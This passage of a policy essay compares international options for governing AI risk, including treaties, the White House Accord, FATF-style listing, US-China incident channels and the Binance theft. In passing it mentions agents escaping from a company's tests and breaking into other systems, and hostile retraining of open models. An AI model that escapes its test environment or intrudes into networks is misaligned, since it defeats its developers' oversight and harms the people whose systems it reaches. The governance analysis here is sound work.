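Members must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also exchange useful information about these risks "as appropriate", including risks that arise in research. If Australia and the United States were both members, this clause might cover an agent that escapes from a company's test, although "as appropriate" gives governments wide discretion to withhold information. The convention exempts national security, and it lets each government choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means.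 The hospital's government could ask the developer's government how it had assessed the risk of releasing the model, but no court could penalize an inadequate answer.

### China's organisation and Britain's compact

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in July 2026. Chinese officials present the organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai, as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private expert discussion in which speakers noted that few African countries had signed and said the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. An American think tank published that summary, and its guests would probably be sceptical of a Chinese project.

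The organisation could still matter for open-weight models, because Chinese companies make many of the best ones. If the gang had used a Chinese model and the hospital were in a member country, that country's government would have a regular channel to Beijing. China could also use the organisation to promote safety tests before release. It hasn't announced a testing rule for members, and countries that joined to get access to Chinese models may not want one.

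Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to the prime minister's office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20's membership suits the problem because it includes the two countries with leading developers, as well as India, Brazil and the African Union. However, the G20 works by consensus, so any member can insist on weaker wording, and its declarations are not treaties.

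The G20 has sometimes changed the behaviour of countries outside it. In 2009 its leaders threatened tax havens with sanctions, and the havens signed more than 300 treaties on exchanging bank information by the end of the year. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), by the economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman, found that tax evaders mostly moved their deposits to havens that had no treaty with their home country. A compact on AI incidents could have the same weakness if developers or resellers moved to countries that ignored it.

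### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six American companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that they agreed to set up:

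1. Controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not break into other systems.

2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.

3. An outside auditor who checks the controls independently.

4. A committee of independent board members who hear from everyone above.

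In December the companies and the government's AI task force set an end-of-month deadline for the companies to hire their auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

No foreign government or company signed the accord, and it creates no new legal requirement, even in the United States. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding", while Trump called it morally binding. A company that advertised its compliance and then skipped the audits might face a lawsuit for misleading customers, like the ones Virginia and Oregon have brought over Grok. That claim would still rest on existing American law.

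People abroad could still benefit, because these companies offer much the same models in many countries. An auditor at OpenAI in late May might have asked why the company was continuing a test from which models had escaped. But the four layers do not include telling a foreign government about a break-in, so Australia might not have received its email any sooner.

In the hospital case, the accord would help only if one of its six members had released the model. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published open weights, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are outside the accord and are likely to stay outside for now, since Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

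### A convention with licences

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty that would go much further. A framework convention sets out goals and procedures first and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention works this way. Their first protocol would deal with global safety and would sort AI systems by risk:

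| Risk | What the protocol would do |
|---|---|
| Low | Require no international regulation |
| Higher | Require a licence based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Allow development only in a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | Prohibit development until there are adequate safety measures |

A council of governments would make the political decisions, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would set standards and monitor countries, and another body would settle disputes.

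Under this system, the developer in the hospital case might have needed a licence. The agency could have required the developer to retrain the model for harm to test how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did with its own open models. The developer's government could have refused the licence if the result was too dangerous. If that government had ignored the standard, the hospital's country could have taken it to the dispute body. The convention would not help much with catching the gang.

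The hardest part would be sorting the systems into tiers. Developers have to decide where to train a model before they train it, but they often discover what it can do only afterward. Governments would also have to agree on the limits between tiers, and the experiments with uncertain thresholds suggest that vague limits would undermine cooperation. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of countries start the protocol and eventually make it universal. Until then, the gang could use a model from a country outside the group.

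### A UN platform for emergencies

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, prefers to build on the UN. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly. The platform would begin by coordinating the UN's existing bodies and could gradually acquire binding rules through conventions. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work, with contributors from companies including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

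To address misuse, the proposal would standardise how countries share information, investigate jointly and collect evidence. The model for this is the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which China has not joined. Governments would also agree in advance on emergency procedures for suspending a dangerous experiment, halting the use of an AI model or freezing money.

For the hospital, freezing the ransom would probably be the most useful of these. Halting a model would work better against an agent running on a company's own computers, provided the company's government cooperated. If that government refused, somebody would need the authority to overrule it, and powerful countries rarely give the UN that authority.

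### Inspectors on the nuclear model

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the world would eventually need a body like the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, for the most powerful AI. The new body could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them.

Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. They declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors count the material, seal containers and install cameras. If the material doesn't match the records, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

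An international AI agency could monitor computer chips in some of the ways nuclear inspectors monitor uranium. Training a frontier model usually takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, compare their use with the company's records and check that the company had run the required tests. The comparison with uranium fails once a model is released, because others can copy the model while the company still has it.

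Inspectors could therefore have helped the hospital only before the model came out, and perhaps not even then. Altman and colleagues wanted to leave models below a high capability threshold unregulated, including open-source ones, and the gang's model might well have been below that threshold.

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, partly because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. Many countries later agreed to wider access, but the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at sites they choose. If the United States and China obtained the same exemption for AI, they could keep inspectors away from the leading models.

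### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, has persuaded most of the world to adopt similar laws against money laundering, although it has no treaty and no inspectors with legal powers. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, mostly through regional bodies.

1. The members agree on common standards, currently 40 recommendations. Under them, for example, banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

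2. Experts from other countries review each country in turn. They grade its laws against the 40 recommendations. They also visit to judge how well the system works in practice, using 11 separate measures.

3. A country with serious failings normally gets a year to make progress.

4. If it doesn't make enough, the FATF may add it to a public "grey list" and agree on a plan of repairs. It keeps a shorter "black list" for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, and asks other countries to take stronger measures against them.

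Banks do most of the enforcement of FATF standards, and the FATF itself doesn't fine anyone. Banks regard business with a listed country as risky, so they either check it more carefully or avoid it. A country can come under this pressure without having had any say in the standards.

### Whether listing works

Listing seems to change laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listing led significantly more countries to make financing terrorism a crime, partly because of pressure from banks.

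The economic cost to listed countries is less certain. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to adjust for differences between countries, but investors may have been reacting partly to the weaknesses that got a country listed. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used records of bank payments and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. This suggests a much milder shock, though the study counted payments rather than measuring inflows as a share of GDP.

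There is much less evidence that the system reduces crime. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to use them effectively. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That estimate is old and rough, but even if authorities now seized ten times that share, criminals would keep more than 90% of the money.

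This system places some burdens on poorer countries. They need trained regulators and investigators, who are scarce, and their citizens may lose services when foreign banks decide a whole type of customer is too risky. In 2013 the British bank Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to support their families. Barclays was responding to anti-laundering rules in general rather than to a new listing, but listing adds to the same pressure. Some governments have also used rules against terrorist financing to harass charities. The FATF began studying these unintended effects in 2021. It has since changed its listing process to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and it normally gives the least developed countries two years to improve instead of one.

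### What an AI version could check

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify countries whose oversight of AI met a common standard. The organisation would therefore not have to inspect every company. Members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping as precedents.

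Such a body should check things that reviewers can observe in a short visit. Several of the failures in real cases would qualify.

| Standard | How reviewers could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| An office answers foreign warnings at any hour | Call it one night without notice | Whether anybody acts on the warning |
| Developers test open-weight models for hostile retraining | Read the tests and repeat a few | Methods that nobody has tried |
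| Resellers of model access identify their customers | Try to buy access under a false name | Resellers the government doesn't know about |
| Police help with foreign cases promptly | Time a sample of past requests | Cases in which nobody bothered to ask |
| Developers report serious incidents | Compare the reports with company logs | Incidents that the company never noticed |

In the hospital case, this would put some pressure on both of the other countries. The gang's country would risk a public listing if its police regularly ignored requests, and the developer's country would risk one if it let companies skip the retraining test.

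The pressure might be weaker than in finance, because almost every country needs foreign banks, but a country that shelters scam groups may export no AI products. An open-weight model also needs no access to a foreign market once people can download it. Cloud companies and chip sellers could partly play the banks' role by refusing customers in listed countries. This would also harm innocent customers, much as the closure of money-transfer accounts harmed Somali families.

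Listing a powerful country would be harder still. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by late 2025 it had not put Russia on either list despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Few governments would tell their hospitals and banks to stop using American or Chinese models because of a bad review. An AI version of the FATF would probably work best on medium-sized countries with careless resellers or slow police. It should review the poorest countries last, since a government with three technology officials shouldn't have to spend a year preparing them.

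### One new institution or several old ones

The case for a single structure is that governments have created too many separate ones. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) attributes incompatible rules and falling trust to uncoordinated initiatives. It proposes a roadmap to bring these initiatives into one framework, with annexes that governments could negotiate separately. This would particularly help small countries, which cannot send experts to many separate meetings.

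Others think that governments should use existing institutions. One speaker in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate these institutions instead of creating new frameworks. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp accept that a central body could be more powerful and efficient. But they warn that it might be slow and brittle, and that getting stuck with a badly designed one could be worse than having many separate bodies.

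Cass-Beggs and colleagues partly answer this. Under their proposal, governments could add or amend protocols without renegotiating the whole convention, and would use existing bodies where possible. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to negotiate the overall structure first or start by fixing the parts.

The hospital case favours improving existing institutions over creating a new one. Police can already use INTERPOL and the cybercrime treaties, and national cyber agencies can warn other hospitals. The gang would probably collect its ransom through cryptocurrency businesses, which the FATF's standards have covered since 2019. These bodies need more staff and quicker procedures, but a new organisation would take years to build the same expertise.

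But none of them decides whether a model is safe to release openly. The countries with leading developers could negotiate a separate agreement on open release, perhaps starting with the retraining test, and invite other countries to join as their developers catch up. The UN could help the remaining countries by keeping one list of whom to call for each kind of problem, so that an official at the hospital's health ministry would not need to know which of five organisations handles stolen data.

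## Political and practical obstacles between states

An official who knows whom to call in another country may still get no help. The other government may distrust the caller, profit from the crime, have no way to prove it kept its promises, or have nobody available to respond. These problems affect every kind of coordination, from private warnings to treaties.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

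American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Tanner and colleagues saw the divide between the two countries widen over the summer of 2026, but in September Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington and they agreed to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of these arrangements.

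CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The English version of the Chinese announcement still called it AI. The difference in name hardly matters, but a disagreement about what counts as an incident would matter a great deal. The sentences announcing the channel do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name the officials who will answer.

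*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the two countries to meet for the dialogue by November. By the middle of that month, the two presidents were publicly disagreeing again, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates. China supports international rules in principle, but it has not joined the Budapest Convention and denies American accusations that its developers copied American models. Neither country has publicly agreed to limit its own models or to let the other inspect its developers.

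These refusals do not rule out the incident channel, because a warning that an American company's agent has escaped into Chinese networks is not global regulation. A harder problem is that a government may not answer during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China's defence ministry declined. A channel for AI incidents would be most useful during such a crisis, so both countries should agree in advance to keep it open during disputes and test it regularly.

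People who want the United States and China to cooperate often suggest starting with crime by private groups. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia steal from both Americans and Chinese, and closing one gives neither country a military advantage. Police can also exchange bank records without revealing anything about their countries' best AI models.

But even this common ground is unreliable. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate, over forced-labour scam compounds and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency then alleged that American government hackers had stolen the bitcoin years earlier. In January 2026, Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China, not the United States. Both countries had pursued Chen, but as competitors. China got the suspect and the United States got the money, so American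 prosecutors may find it hard to question Chen, and Chinese victims may find it hard to claim any of the bitcoin.

Unrelated disputes can also interrupt police work. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the American House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended cooperation with the United States on legal assistance in criminal cases and on transnational crime. The best protection is probably to send routine requests through bodies such as INTERPOL, to which both countries belong. A government can still refuse these requests, but other members can continue their investigations while the two countries quarrel.

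### When a government profits from the crime

Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole roughly $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI stated that North Korea "was responsible", as Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. If the FBI is right, the government that could arrest the thieves benefits from the theft.

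AI played a small part in the attack on Binance. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports the company's account, in which the attackers began in June, using a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into engineers' computers. On 20 October, according to Binance, they used one of its internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' machines. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says none of the other steps required an AI model. Segal's company sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, which gives him a reason to emphasise fake interviews. But the steps he lists, such as exploiting reused passwords and an engineer's overly broad permissions, are old methods.

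The thieves then moved the money quickly. Elliptic, an analysis firm cited in Greig (2026), *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 cryptocurrency wallets, with a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought this was ordinary automation overseen by people, not the work of an AI agent. An AI developer's safeguards would therefore have done little to prevent the theft or the laundering. The case is much better evidence about what other countries can do when a government shelters offenders.

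Freezing money had the largest effect. The US Secret Service said it began working with cryptocurrency companies within minutes of the attack, and outside experts estimated that about $3 billion had been frozen by 2 November. The FBI published the thieves' addresses so that exchanges anywhere could refuse their transactions. Some platforms replied that they were decentralised and could not block anyone. American agents later used court orders to recover more of the money, according to *US cracks down on North Korean cryptocurrency-theft scheme, recovers more Binance funds* (Geller, 2026).

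About $3.3 billion was still moving when the experts made their estimate. If the authorities recovered none of it and launderers kept a third, North Korea would gain about $2.2 billion, a large sum for an economy of around $30 billion a year by South Korean estimates. Freezing half the money compensates some victims but is unlikely to deter the next theft.

Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that this group quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. After that, a freeze costs the launderers money, not North Korea. It may still hurt North Korea later, because launderers who have lost money will probably demand a bigger cut next time. The handoff also means that China could arrest the launderers, which the United States can't do. The two countries are supposed to be able to cooperate against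 private criminals like these, but the launderers' customer is a government that China has long protected from outside pressure.

Sanctions similarly reach people who help the offenders from abroad. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* announced sanctions against ten people and one organisation over schemes in which North Koreans take remote technology jobs under false identities. Such sanctions block any property the targets have in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them. Many foreign banks also avoid the targets, which is a serious problem for brokers but has little effect on hackers in Pyongyang who don't need a bank account.

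UN sanctions bind every member, but enforcement depends on each government. The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026) reports that after the theft the United States urged all UN members to enforce the existing sanctions. South Korea was considering its own cyber sanctions but had not decided. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries have since set up a replacement, but it lacks the Security Council's authority.

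Indictments rarely lead to a trial while the suspect stays in their home country. American prosecutors charged the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok in 2018 over attacks that included WannaCry, and no arrest followed. But suspects who travel abroad risk extradition. In 2021 Malaysia extradited Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman whom the United States accused of laundering money to evade sanctions. North Korea broke off relations with Malaysia in response, and some governments would not extradite a suspect if they expected the same result.

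A government that shelters criminals may also start to cooperate if it wants something. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from American companies, and said it was acting on an American request. It invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended. Governments should take such chances when they arise, but a victim can't rely on them.

The more dependable approach is to concentrate on the parts of the crime outside the country that shelters the criminals: the victim's defences, the helpers and the money. Some improvements are very cheap. For example, Segal recommends that companies promise not to punish employees who admit they ran a malicious file while interviewing for another job. Without that promise, the first person to suspect a break-in has a good reason to keep quiet.

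### Promises that outsiders cannot check

North Korea would probably break a promise to stop stealing, but even governments that intend to keep their promises about AI may struggle to prove that they are doing so. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) summarises two expert discussions held in February 2026. It states that no independent international institution has the mandate or capacity to evaluate whether commitments on AI safety "are actually being met". This gap matters more for some commitments than for others.

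| Promise | How well outsiders can check it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy on releasing models | Easily, by reading it | A common format |
| Answer foreign police requests within ten days | Easily, since the police know when the answer arrives | Published response times |
| Tell victims about incidents | Only when someone else discovers the incident | Access to company logs and protection for whistleblowers |
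| Monitor users for misuse | Partly | Test accounts and samples of the company's records |
| Withhold a dangerous capability | Hardly at all | Inspectors, and chips that record what they run |

Auditors can use test accounts to catch a careless company. If a company promises to close every account that runs scams but overlooks one in ten, an auditor who opens 30 fake scam accounts has a 96% chance of finding at least one failure. If the company overlooks only one in a hundred, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor needs about 300 accounts to raise it to 95%, which is still affordable. But the method would work badly if a government had told the company to ignore accounts run by the government's spies, because the auditor's accounts would not be exempt.

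It is hard to verify that a country has no AI model with a particular dangerous capability. A test can show whether one model can design a computer virus, but not whether the government has another that can. Verification is also a problem for the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

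Qiao and colleagues suggest checking AI commitments at three levels. Reviewers would start with a company's documents, then test how its models behave, and eventually use technical methods. One such method is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. These records could let an inspector confirm, without seeing a model's weights, that a data centre was running the agreed version with its safeguards. Another method is a privacy-preserving audit, in which an outside tester runs agreed questions in a sealed system that reveals only the score. These methods could make inspection more acceptable to governments that fear losing trade secrets to a rival.

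Attestation isn't ready to settle disputes between hostile states. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal the keys used to sign attestation records, using less than $1,000 of equipment. A government can get physical access to any server on its territory. Attestation also provides no information about chips that a country hasn't declared. It could still be useful between countries that broadly trust each other, or as one check among several.

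Private companies can sometimes provide independent evidence that a country has changed its behaviour, though it is harder to show that an agreement caused the change. In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye, which had its own evidence from investigating break-ins for its customers, reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that successful intrusions by China-based groups had fallen. The fall had begun in mid-2014, so the promise may have contributed little.

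States can best address the verification problem by starting with promises that are easy to check. If China promises to preserve a suspect's records within a day of a request, the police who asked will soon know whether it did. Such promises would help many fraud victims but would not stop a dangerous model from spreading. An agreement to withhold such a model would need inspectors or would have to rely mostly on each government's interest in keeping it from criminals.

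### Too few trained people

A government can't keep even an easily checked promise if it has nobody to do the work. Qiao and colleagues' assessment of 24 countries, published in November 2026 for the World Internet Conference, gives an idea of how common this is.

The project's leaders came from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Cambridge University. Staff from Chinese institutions and from the conference wrote the text, with contributions from many others, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. Some of these companies have an interest in how governments regulate them. However, the assessment gives no overall scores or rankings, which leaves less room to flatter one country or embarrass another.

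The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it had an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They looked for answers in laws, official websites and other public records, and counted actions such as exercises or enforcement only if they took place between January 2024 and August 2026. They then grouped the questions under 22 indicators and graded each indicator from S, the best, down to D. A grade of S or A meant that a country had "relatively stable arrangements".

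| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Participating in international bodies and standards | More than half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Fewer than 30% |
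| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |

Governments attend meetings more reliably than they practise working together. But the low figure for incident reporting partly reflects a strict standard. To earn an A, a country needed an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of officials handling a real AI incident. A country with a good new law but no public case would get a B. The researchers also recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence, so they probably missed some arrangements, particularly in countries that publish little.

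The sample is skewed toward richer countries, with 13 from the high-income group and only three from the lower-middle- and low-income groups (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The researchers also chose countries partly by how much public information was available. The share of all the world's governments with stable incident reporting is therefore probably below a quarter. Tewari and Hickok note that many Pacific countries still lack even data protection frameworks.

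Not every country needs a full AI safety office. Several small countries could share an emergency team, and exercises can show where a modest amount of money would do the most good. allAfrica cites NATO's Locked Shields exercise, in which about 4,000 people from 41 countries defended simulated networks in 2026. A joint team from Latvia and Singapore won, which suggests that small countries can become very good at defending networks. Both countries are relatively wealthy, however, and an African version would need funding for staff who can apply the lessons afterward.

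### Treaties and the speed of AI

AI can change a great deal while governments wait for a treaty to take effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR found that the length of tasks AI systems complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. There were signs that the doubling time had been closer to four months from 2024. The table uses the four-month doubling time.

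| Agreement | Opened for signature | Took effect | Doublings that would fit in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification convention | September 1986 | October 1986 | Less than 1 |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 4 |
| UN organised crime convention | December 2000 | September 2003 | About 8 |
| Budapest Convention | November 2001 | July 2004 | About 8 |
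| Malabo Convention | June 2014 | June 2023 | About 27 |
| UN cybercrime convention | October 2025 | Not yet, by December 2026 | More than 3 so far |

Eight doublings would take an AI system from tasks of one hour to tasks of 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. The comparison is rough, because METR mostly measured software tasks and the trend may not continue. A longer task also isn't necessarily more dangerous. But hacking is largely software work, so a treaty that listed the hacking abilities of concern at signing could be badly out of date by the time it took effect. The table also leaves out negotiations, which took three years for the UN cybercrime convention.

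Governments have several ways to move faster. They can apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed much of world trade this way from 1948 until the 1990s. They can also put technical limits in an annex that is easier to change than the treaty itself. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member six months after formal notice, without new ratification. An AI agreement could update its list of required tests the same way, although governments may hesitate to accept future limits they haven't seen.

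The American and Chinese leaders set up their dialogue and incident channel by announcing them. This was much faster than negotiating a treaty, but either government could abandon them just as quickly.

Participants in the discussions that Tewari and Hickok summarise drew a different lesson from cybersecurity, where cooperation developed over decades and produced lasting habits of sharing information. Such habits are valuable, but there may not be decades to build them for AI, so it makes more sense to use the existing cybersecurity networks and give their members new contacts at AI companies.

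Treaty duties about procedure stay useful much longer than duties about particular AI models. For example, police can use the Budapest Convention's 24-hour contact points to have a chatbot's records preserved, although the negotiators in 2001 were not thinking about AI.
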